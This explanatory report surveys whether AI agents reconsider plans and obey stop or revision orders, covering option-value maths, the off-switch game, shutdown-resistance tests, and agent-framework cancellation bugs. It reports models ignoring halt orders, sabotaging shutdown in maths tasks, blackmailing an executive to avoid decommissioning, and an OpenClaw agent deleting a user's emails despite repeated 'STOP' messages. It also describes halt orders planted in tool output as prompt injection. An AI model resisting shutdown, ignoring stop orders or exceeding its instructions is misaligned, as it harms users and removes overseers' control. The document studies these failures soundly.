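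Schut and Wooldridge's rule responds to the general rate of change, but Cariani objects that it ignores the value and distance of new holes. The rule also makes an agent more likely to keep to its plan near the edge of the grid, simply because the agent is farther from the other squares on average there.

Cariani proposes that the agent compare the new option with the current plan on several features that it can check with almost no effort, each with its own threshold. The agent reconsiders if the new option is better by more than the threshold on any of them. Suppose an agent has chosen a flight and its thresholds are $50 and two hours. It finds a flight that costs $80 less, so it reconsiders. It then makes a full comparison, discovers that the cheaper flight leaves from a distant airport, and keeps the original one. Reconsidering was still reasonable, because a saving of $80 often would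 have justified a change.

An agent with separate thresholds can miss small improvements that add up. A flight that is $45 cheaper, 90 minutes faster and more convenient at both ends might be clearly better, but the agent would ignore it if no single difference crossed its threshold. Cariani has not yet compared the proposal with rival proposals in simulations.

### What is it worth to keep an option open?

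A Tileworld agent that walks to the wrong hole loses only time. When a step is irreversible, the agent also has to consider what it might learn by waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of waiting in 1974 papers on environmental preservation.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now, develop it later or preserve it, and development is permanent. The future benefits are uncertain today but will be known in the next period. If the owner has to settle the future use of the land today, the best available future benefit is

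max{E[*benefit of developing*], E[*benefit of preserving*]},

where E means the average over all possible outcomes. An owner who waits can choose after learning which is better, and so expects

E[max{*benefit of developing*, *benefit of preserving*}].

The expected value of choosing after the outcome is known is never smaller than that of choosing beforehand, because the owner can pick the better use in each case. The difference is the *option value* of not having developed yet. It exists even for an owner who does not mind risk.

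The following example puts numbers on this. A project pays +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, and doing nothing pays 0. The agent has three choices:

- Commit now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Wait to learn the outcome, at a cost of 1, and start only if it is good: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.
- Start now and abort if the outcome turns out to be bad, for a loss of 3: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 8.7.

If the agent lost nothing by waiting to learn the outcome, waiting would be worth 9. The option value is therefore 9 − 7 = 2, which is the most the agent should give up to wait. Starting at once does even better here, because the agent loses value by aborting only one time in ten, an average of 0.3, but loses value by waiting every time.

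The ranking changes if the numbers do. Each row of this table changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | New ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting costs less than 0.3 | Waiting beats starting with the option to abort |
| Waiting costs more than 2 | Committing beats waiting |
| Aborting loses more than 10 | Waiting beats starting with the option to abort |
| The project fails more than a third of the time | Waiting beats starting with the option to abort |
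| The project fails less than 5% of the time | Committing beats waiting |

The option to abort is also worth 8.7 only if aborting always works. Suppose it works with probability *r* and the project otherwise runs on to lose 20. Starting now is then worth

9 − 0.1 × (3*r* + 20 × (1 − *r*)) = 7 + 1.7*r*,

which is more than the 8 from waiting only if *r* is above about 59%. Someone who starts a risky task in the belief that they can always call it off should therefore find out whether they can.

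False alarms also reduce the value of the option to abort. Each time the agent aborts a good project, it turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 3. If more than about 15% of good projects trigger a false alarm, the agent does better if it ignores the alarms and commits.

Waiting has value only if the agent learns something while waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But an AI agent often finds out whether a repair works only by trying it. If the agent in the example learned nothing by waiting, it would lose 1 and then face the same choice. An agent in that position does better to start with a small, reversible trial, such as repairing one copy of a file before changing the rest.

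### Fixed plans and continual replanning

An agent built on a language model can write out all its steps before carrying them out, or it can choose each step after reading the result of the last one. Even an agent that plans first usually receives the result of each tool call, so it has many chances to change course. It loses those chances if it combines many steps in one call. If it runs a script of 50 shell commands, for example, the model normally receives the results only after the script has finished, when a mistake in the second command may already have affected the 48 that follow it.

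Reviewing the plan after every step can take more time than it saves. Suppose a task has 200 steps and each review takes as long as two steps. Before each step, there is a 1% chance of a change that makes the rest of the plan useless until the next review fixes it. The extra time, measured in steps, is roughly as follows.

| Review the plan | Time spent on reviews | Steps wasted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
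| Never | 0 | 114 | 114 |
| After every 20 steps | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| After every step | 400 | 2 | 402 |

Although simplified, this calculation shows why neither never reviewing nor reviewing at every step is a good general rule. Reviewing every 20 steps results in about a third of the loss from never reviewing, and a tenth of the loss from reviewing at every step.

Frequent review becomes better than occasional review when mistaken steps do real damage. If each mistaken step does as much harm as 100 wasted steps, the total loss is equivalent to about 2,000 steps when the agent reviews its plan every 20 steps, and about 600 when it reviews after every step. Most tasks have only a few steps this dangerous. An agent that cleans up a database might read hundreds of records and then delete some of them. It makes sense to review the plan only occasionally while reading, and then just before the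 deletion, because a review afterwards would be too late.

Replanning can also make a plan worse. Schut and Wooldridge assumed that their agent always chose the nearest hole and the fastest route to it, so a new plan was never worse than the old one given the information the agent had. A language model's new plan can be worse, because it may omit a requirement that the first plan met or change the approach in response to misleading text on a web page. Keeping to a fixed plan reduces these risks and lets a person check the plan before work begins, including where the irreversible steps are. That check is less useful if the agent rewrites the plan soon afterwards.

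A partial plan of the kind Bratman and colleagues described can combine some of these advantages. The agent fixes the goal, the limits and the main stages in advance but leaves the details open. An agent that organizes a conference might settle the date, the budget and the rule that nobody signs a contract without approval, then choose a hotel once it has prices. If a hotel is full, the agent replaces that step without reconsidering the date.

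### Reconsidering is different from obeying

An agent reconsiders when it rethinks its plan based on its own beliefs and goals. Recall has to work even when the agent has reconsidered and would continue. Either can exist without the other. The owner of a washing machine can stop it by switching it off, although it never reconsiders its programme. A cautious Tileworld agent reconsiders at every step, but nothing in its design makes it stop when told to.

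None of Rao and Georgeff's strategies guarantees obedience to a halt order. A blindly committed agent continues until it has finished. A single-minded agent continues for as long as it thinks the task is possible, so withdrawing its access might stop it, but asking it to stop would not. An open-minded agent stops only if the order changes its goals.

Bratman and colleagues' filter could even make matters worse, because a halt order conflicts with every remaining step of the plan, and the filter normally screens out such options. Adding halt orders to the list of overrides would solve only part of the problem. An override leads to deliberation, and the agent might then conclude that finishing the task was better. For recall to work, the order has to take effect without the agent first agreeing to it. A user's change to a running task needs similar treatment, but the agent also has to deliberate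 about how to carry out the new instructions.

A better rule for reconsidering cannot replace the ability to be stopped by an order, because the person giving the order may know something that the agent does not. Suppose the agent in the project example has started work and correctly calculates from the information it has that finishing will pay 10. Its owner has just learned that the customer has gone bankrupt and will pay nothing. Further thought would not reveal a mistake in the agent's calculation, but the agent should still stop when its owner tells it to.

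## Do AI agents stop or change course when told to?

In tests from 2026, some AI models stopped almost every time they were told to, and others almost never did. How often a model stopped also depended on the wording of the order and where it appeared. An agent may fail to detect the order, or may detect it and carry on. If the order changes the task instead of ending it, the agent may also try to comply but get the new task wrong.

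### What an agent gains by letting people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent has a reason to accept being stopped. In the model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +5 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth

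- acting at once: 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1
- deferring to a human who knows whether the action is good: 0.6 × 5 = 3
- deferring to a human who chooses wrongly at rate *r*: 0.6 × 5 × (1 − *r*) − 0.4 × 5 × *r* = 3 − 5*r*.

Deferring is better than acting when *r* is below 40%, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. So in this example, the robot should defer to anyone who errs less often than it does. If it becomes 95% sure that the action is good, it should defer only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time.

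Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it is unsure whether its action would help or harm. A robot that is certain of its goal has no such reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. That can be appropriate, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that making the robot as unsure as possible would not solve the problem, because the robot would then be too inefficient to be useful. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

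Interruptions can also affect what an agent learns in training. If people often stop a cleaning robot in the kitchen, it might learn to avoid the kitchen. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) treated an interruption as forcing the agent to follow a different policy for choosing its actions. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed that "off-policy" methods, which can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, still find the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often people interrupt. Interruptions therefore need not distort learning, but this result doesn't show that the trained agent will obey an order to stop.

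*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that gives a reason to expect agents to resist shutdown. The theorem concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not mind tampering with the button in itself. If this agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button. Even a slight preference is enough, because tampering has no downside for the agent in the model.

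Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares what people want may prefer obeying the request to ignoring it. His dog would rather eat the things it finds on walks, but drops them when told. Whether this reply holds depends on how much weight the agent gives to people's wishes, which no theorem can establish for a particular model.

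Thornley and others have proposed training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, which would remove the motive to resist being stopped. Thorstad objects that such an agent would also pass up the benefits of running longer when nobody minds.

### Agents that noticed a halt order and kept working

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents the routine job of reporting a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After its first or second command, the agent received an order to stop issuing commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The order arrived as a message in the conversation in half the trials and at the end of the output from the agent's most recent command in the other half.

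| Model | Where the order appeared | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (2024) | Message | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (2024) | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first 40 trials, the two OpenAI models ran an average of about 2.5 more commands after the order to stop, essentially the rest of the job. When the order came as a message, they tended to finish the job, write their summary and only then mention that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology. Gemini usually noticed the order and obeyed it, although in at least three trials it mentioned the order and carried on. It completed the job in all ten runs that had no halt order, so it was not simply stopping early.

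The job was short and harmless, and Munirathinam counted any command the agent ran after the order as a failure to stop. An agent with two quick checks left may have been finishing up rather than disregarding the order. The order explicitly ruled out finishing the job, but an owner would mind two more disk checks much less than two more deletions. With 20 trials, Gemini's true rate could be from 56% to 94%.

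Munirathinam also tested whether agents would withdraw before starting when a login notice prohibited automated access. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Yet GPT-4o mini never obeyed a halt order in the middle of the job, while Gemini, which withdrew least often at login, obeyed the halt order most often. An owner therefore cannot infer that an agent will stop once it is working because it obeys a notice at login.

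In a smaller test, the instructions also included a statement that the server's owner had authorized the check. GPT-4o then went ahead despite the notice in four of five trials, which may be the right choice for an agent that really has permission. GPT-4o mini still withdrew every time.

On a separate mock task, again with the stop order in tool output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 trials. Five other models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in zero to five of 20. When software, rather than the model, ended the run as soon as the order appeared, all 120 runs stopped.

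### Were the agents right to ignore the order?

Agents read files, web pages and command output that strangers may have written. An attacker can hide instructions in this text, which is called *prompt injection*, so a careful agent treats the text as information rather than as orders. Otherwise, anyone who could edit a file the agent reads could halt its work. On this view, GPT-4o was right to ignore a halt order in command output, and Gemini's 16 stops may mean that it is easy to fool.

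This could explain the trials in which the order appeared in command output. It does not explain well the 20 trials in which the order came as a message, the usual route for instructions, and the agents acknowledged it and kept working. Nor does it explain well why GPT-4o mini obeyed the login notice every time, since that notice also arrived as tool output.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2026 in a way that helps to separate caution from disobedience. They took recorded sessions of coding agents, cut each one off partway through, added a halt order and recorded what the model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the order and ten cut-off points, for a total of 63,000 tests. In these main runs, the model could ask the harness to check a digital signature showing that the order came from its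 trusted operator.

They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, they planted a halt order in a file or database result that the agent read while working, and stopping counted as a mistake by the agent. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks.

| Model | Stopped, signature check available | Stopped, no check | Stopped for a planted order |
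| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

The results for Fable 5, Anthropic's model, fit the injection explanation well. It stopped more often when it could check the signature, and it accepted only one planted order as genuine. With the check, it never refused an order or kept working on these tasks, though 6.1% of its responses contained neither a decision to stop nor further work. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped less often with the check than without it. A fifth of its responses with the check also contained neither a decision nor further work, so the extra procedure may have confused it.

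In tests by Biyani and colleagues, three models could often tell a genuine stop order from a planted one by where it appeared. All the planted orders used the same wording, an emergency halt requested by a human overseer. When a genuine but unsigned order used this wording, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped and Fable 5 stopped 96% of the time, yet all three ignored most of the planted copies. Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check an order's source, agents can avoid obeying planted orders only by ignoring genuine ones, and the reverse, but these results suggest that the tradeoff is less severe.

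When models carried on in the Terminal-Bench runs with a signature check, the most common reason they gave was suspicion of the order, in 39% of cases. But few of the suspicious responses used the check, which could have shown whether the order was genuine. Some models also carried on after the check had confirmed the order, which caution about injected instructions cannot explain. Qwen carried on in 5.4% of the confirmed cases in SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Kimi confirmed one order and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

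A few apparent refusals were probably mistakes about the procedure. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures for which Biyani and colleagues could assign a reason, the model said it accepted the order but chose the command for postponing a shutdown instead of the one for stopping.

### How wording and timing change the response

All six orders told the agent to stop, but they gave different reasons. The failure rates below pool the seven models on Terminal-Bench, without the signature check.

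| What the order gave as its source or reason | Did not stop |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has used 95% of its budget of tokens (units of text) | 31% |
| None, only "Stop now, please" and an instruction not to continue | 24% |
| A scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 23% |
| An outage elsewhere needs the resources | 18% |
| The requesting team has cancelled the task | 5% |
| A human overseer has requested an emergency halt | 3% |

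Fable 5 failed to stop after 70% of the budget warnings, although each included the instruction to "terminate immediately". Some models treated the warning as a deadline. Kimi, for instance, wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An owner might therefore get better results by writing that a person has ordered the halt, or that nobody wants the work any more. The wording that failed most often varied by setting. In the developer sessions, where models could check the signature, it was the plain request to stop, with a failure rate of 2.7%. In nearly half of those failures with an assigned reason, the model accepted the order but chose the wrong command.

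In the runs without a signature check, the agents usually did not announce that they would not stop. Of 502 failures across two collections of tasks, 385 involved no formal refusal or request for delay, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed more than three-quarters of the failures.

The timing of the order also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With the check available, Qwen refused or kept working in 22% of the Terminal-Bench tests when the order came in the first tenth of the session, and in 3% when it came in the last tenth. Its responses showed less suspicion as the session went on. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, DeepSeek's rate of refusing or continuing rose from 1.6% to 6.1% over the same span. Across all the models on that set, claims that the work was nearly finished also became more common towards the end. Timing matters for recall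 because the irreversible steps in many tasks, such as publishing or deleting, come late.

A newer model can be less likely to stop than an older one. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models the plain request to stop, once in each of 50 software repairs, with no signature check. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 stopped every time. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of cases, compared with 8% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 5 was also among the models that rarely stopped on Munirathinam's mock task. Companies have released more models since these tests, and an owner would need to test a new version rather than assume it behaves like the last one.

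The rates also come from a single response to each order. Biyani and colleagues blocked any commands that a model proposed after the order, so a model's decision to stop does not show that a real task would have ended.

### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

If an agent ignores a halt order, its owner can still try something else, such as cutting off its access, but may lose that option if the agent interferes with the shutdown itself. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues tested for such interference in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

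By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. The rates changed when Schlatter and colleagues added instructions:

- When the user's instructions told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time, o3 2% and Grok 4 72%.
- When the instructions made clear that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time.
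- When they said that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a higher maximum from the same research, which included more than 100,000 trials. Some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. That figure presumably comes from a different version of the instruction.

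The high rates in the first condition are weak evidence of disobedience. The models had been told to solve the problems and had not been told to accept a shutdown, so they could reasonably have thought the user wanted them to continue. GPT-5 and o3 almost always complied once the instructions were clear. Grok 4's 67% is more worrying because it had been told which goal came first.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) repeated the test with three leading models and clearer instructions. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing this, so confusion about the task explains these results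 better than a wish to survive.

Agents can also try to prevent operators from ordering them to stop. In an experiment by Anthropic, leading models worked in a simulated company and learned that an executive planned to decommission them. They blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs, according to *The Law of Stop*. The scenario was artificial, but it shows a limit of tests that begin when the order arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would get a perfect score on their tests.

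### Changing a task that is already under way

A revision asks more of an agent than a halt order does, because the agent has to work out which parts of its plan and its earlier work still apply. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test of this called InterruptBench. It contains 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map service. For each task they wrote three versions in which the user changes the request partway through:

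- an *addition* supplies a missing detail
- a *revision* corrects a mistake
- a *retraction* drops a requirement.

By default, the change arrived after the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it took in an uninterrupted run. Zou and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which the agent met the final request within *k* further actions. They tested six models from 2025.

After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40% and 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 33% and 38%. The other three models did worse. After 30 actions, DeepSeek-V3.1 had completed 30%, a Qwen3 model 26% and Mistral Large 3 23%. Most of the successes came within about 10 actions, so giving an agent more time helped little.

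The three kinds of change differed in difficulty. Agents that never received a revision almost always failed because they were working from a wrong instruction. When Opus received the revision, it succeeded more than half the time. Agents that were not told of a retraction often succeeded anyway, since a result that meets a withdrawn requirement may still be what the user wants. Telling them mainly helped them finish sooner.

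In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the routes before answering. An agent can say it accepts a change but still give a result based on its earlier actions.

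Some models had more trouble with several changes in a row. In one test, Zou and colleagues gave agents a request that was incomplete, partly wrong and too restrictive, then supplied up to three corrections. After all three corrections, Opus succeeded in 42% of the tasks and Mistral in 14%. DeepSeek did slightly worse after the third correction than after the second, although the third gave it information it needed.

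These success rates reflect more than how well the models adapted. Some of Opus's failures may have come from the difficulty of the website rather than the interruption. The comparison runs do not show how often a model would have succeeded with the complete request from the start, because the agents in those runs never received the change.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a user may want to interrupt that too. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested such interruptions on maths and programming problems. Their main results cover three fairly small models from 2025 with downloadable weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. They recorded each model's full reasoning, then interrupted it at points from 10% to 90% of the way through.

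Some interruptions forced the model to close its reasoning section and answer. Later interruptions generally produced better answers. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, the model sometimes kept reasoning inside its final answer, even though the user wanted it to stop. This made the answer up to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, the model often continued reasoning in code comments.

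Other interruptions were instructions to hurry. These did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, Qwen and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly, which Wu and colleagues call *panic*. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and panic accounted for most of the loss. Kimi also rushed in response to a message about limited resources, the budget warning.

Accuracy fell most when the user corrected the problem itself, by up to 60% if the correction came late. In one programming problem, the user explained that a jury's scores started at 1, not 0. The model compared the correction with the original wording and expressed doubt about which was right. When corrections came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors involved this kind of doubt, even though the models' instructions said to expect updates from the user. GPT-OSS showed much less of this doubt than the other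 two models.

After the correction, Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss entirely on the two easier sets of maths problems but only partly on competition maths and programming, so doubt about the source was not the only problem. The inserted sentence serves the same purpose as the signature check for halt orders, but it doesn't verify the source. A harness that added it to every update would also make forged updates more convincing.

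Unlike InterruptBench, these experiments compare interrupted models with models that were given the right problem from the start. But they involve single answers rather than long tasks with tools. Wu and colleagues also could not run the full test on closed models such as GPT-5, because the companies' interfaces do not let users interrupt the reasoning or add to it.

When a model does accept a correction, continuing can take much less reasoning than starting again. With the inserted sentence, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its original reasoning on the programming problems, even when the correction came late. Stopping at the 90% point and starting again would take about 190%.

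## Why can an agent's work continue after it has been stopped?

An agent's work can continue after a stop order because the order has not yet reached the model, or because the work no longer depends on the model. In either case, the model's willingness to obey makes no difference. In February 2026, an agent kept clearing out its owner's inbox while she sent it repeated messages telling it to stop.

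### Why Summer Yue had to run to her computer

The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced posts by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and described her screenshot of a conversation with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps. Yue was running the agent on a Mac mini and had told it to check her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

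The agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", according to her account in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This stopped the agent because the harness, which carries out the model's commands, was running on that computer.

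Yue's posts do not explain why her messages failed. The model may have read them and carried on, or the harness may not have shown them to the model in time. A software update numbered for the day after Willison's post points to the harness. According to its release notes, *npm openclaw 2026.2.24*, "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" now abort a run without the model having to act on them. Earlier versions treated both as ordinary messages, which may have had to wait for the run to end. OpenClaw began passing messages to a running agent by default only on 29 April, according to realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026).

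Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. In a message to Yue, it wrote that it had trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that it started to wipe the entire inbox. Both could be true, since Yue interrupted it, but neither is an independent count. Archiving is reversible and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have permanently lost few emails.

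The agent also told Yue that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. She had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the agent's reply is poor evidence that the model still had the instruction while it was deleting. Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions includes a rule that the harness should restore such instructions from their original source after compaction. A summary that omitted them would then do less harm.

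### When does a message reach a running agent?

A message to a running agent normally waits until the current tool call has finished, according to the *Steering queue* page of OpenClaw's current documentation. How long it waits depends on how the harness runs the calls. Suppose the model asks for five deletions that take 10 seconds each, and the user's message arrives at second 4.

| How the harness runs the deletions | When the model sees the message | Deletions that go ahead |
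| --- | --- | --- |
| One after another | Second 10 | 1 |
| All at once | Second 10 | 5 |
| As a single script | Second 50 | 5 |

In the first case, OpenClaw finishes the deletion in progress, finds the message and skips the other four. In the second, it has already started all five. A script is a single tool call, so a message could wait many minutes while a script loops through thousands of emails. The comment about looping suggests that Yue's agent may have been running such a script.

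OpenClaw now has a "Send now" link that interrupts some running tools to deliver a message sooner. The link is not available for commands running in the background. If the agent is waiting for a background command, the link ends the wait, but the command keeps running.

Stop commands bypass the model. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that abort a run, including all three of Yue's orders, but each works only when it is the whole message. "Please stop" is on the list, but the harness would presumably pass "please stop deleting my emails" to the model as ordinary text. According to the steering documentation, such a request does not confirm that the run has stopped.

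Even a recognized stop command can leave some work running. OpenClaw advises users to end a background process by asking the agent to run a separate kill command, so the stop depends on the agent again. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) describes a fix for a bug in which a stop command did nothing during a long compaction, because the harness had not registered the compaction as an active run. A harness can cancel only the work it tracks, so the same gap could affect more dangerous work, such as sending emails.

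Joshi tested the rule that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, and the harness Joshi had built failed at least part of the test. It met 11 of the 30 rules on Joshi's checklist and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other five. In another case in the catalogue, a harness saves time by starting a command before the model has finished its reply. If the connection then drops and the harness discards the reply, the command may keep running under an identifier that the model never received, so the model could not cancel it.

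### What should a pause or a cancellation guarantee?

Developers often build agents on a *framework*, ready-made software that supplies much of the harness, including functions to pause for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. Sajjad Khan, in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions control what happens outside the program. He set out four guarantees that an owner would reasonably expect:

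- While the agent waits for a person's approval, no action under the owner's control takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When the agent resumes after a pause, no action takes effect twice.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan inferred the guarantees from the functions' names and documentation, and he claims that the frameworks do less than their users would expect.

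The first guarantee fails when a framework carries out several parts of a plan in parallel. Suppose an agent has to add new code to a product and announce the change to customers, and a person must approve the code first. Events can then unfold as follows:

1. The model requests both actions in one reply, and the framework starts them together.
2. The branch with the code reaches the approval request and pauses.
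3. The other branch is not waiting for anything, so it emails the customers.
4. The framework finishes the step and shows the approval request to the person.
5. The person rejects the code, but the customers have already read that it is in the product.

A faster answer would not help, because the email goes out before the framework allows a reply. Khan confirmed this by varying the pause from zero to two seconds. The parallel action took effect during the pause in all 20 runs at each length.

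### How six frameworks behaved

Khan tested six frameworks, counting the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph separately. He used small programs with no AI model, so the results do not depend on whether a model follows instructions.

| Failure | Frameworks that failed | Frameworks that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A parallel action takes effect during an approval pause | Both versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | None. CrewAI asks for a person's view only after the tool has run, so it has no such pause |
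| An action from before the pause happens again afterwards | Both versions of LangGraph | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| An action takes effect after a cancellation | All six, with at least one type of tool | None |
| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI, CrewAI |

LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes by running the interrupted part of the program again from the beginning. A payment made just before the approval request is therefore sent twice. The three frameworks that avoided this problem save completed work and do not redo it.

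Late actions after a cancellation have a different cause. A framework often runs a slow tool on a separate thread, which works alongside the rest of the program. Cancelling makes the main program stop waiting for the thread, but the thread carries on and may send an email a few seconds later. In three of the Python frameworks, the same kind of tool stopped cleanly when Khan wrote it in a style that lets Python interrupt it. The JavaScript version of LangGraph reported the cancellation but let the action through even then. The same button may therefore have a different effect depending on how a programmer wrote the tool.

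Some of the frameworks without a timeout failure handle timeouts better than others. The OpenAI kit rejects a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, so the developer at least learns of the problem. CrewAI passes the test only because it doesn't report the timeout until the late action has taken effect.

More robust workflow software solves only part of this problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that a program can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but a parallel action still took effect while the program waited for a decision. A tool that never checked in with Temporal also finished after it was cancelled, a risk described in Temporal's documentation. When the tool checked in regularly, it received the cancellation and stopped without carrying out its action.

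### How often does a parallel action escape?

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval request and between one and three outside actions. All 577 actions scheduled in parallel with the request in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on the same branch. So the pause holds back everything beyond the current step, and a developer can protect an action by placing the approval request directly before it.

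Khan then added four real models, which attempted each of three tasks 100 times. An action escaped during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none. An action escaped every time a model requested the sensitive action together with at least one other call, which Khan defined as the dangerous pattern.

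The figure of 215 is better evidence about the frameworks than about everyday risk. Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to produce the pattern. He also put the approval request on one branch of the workflow and the sensitive action on another. The other calls that counted towards the pattern were harmless lookups, so only those would have run during the pause if the request had come directly before the sensitive action.

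In ordinary tasks, models usually avoid the pattern. Khan looked at 431 turns in which GPT-4o or a Claude model used tools in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations written by other researchers. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time, although GPT-4o put two changes into one batch nine times. None of the 71 batches with a sensitive action also included a harmless lookup.

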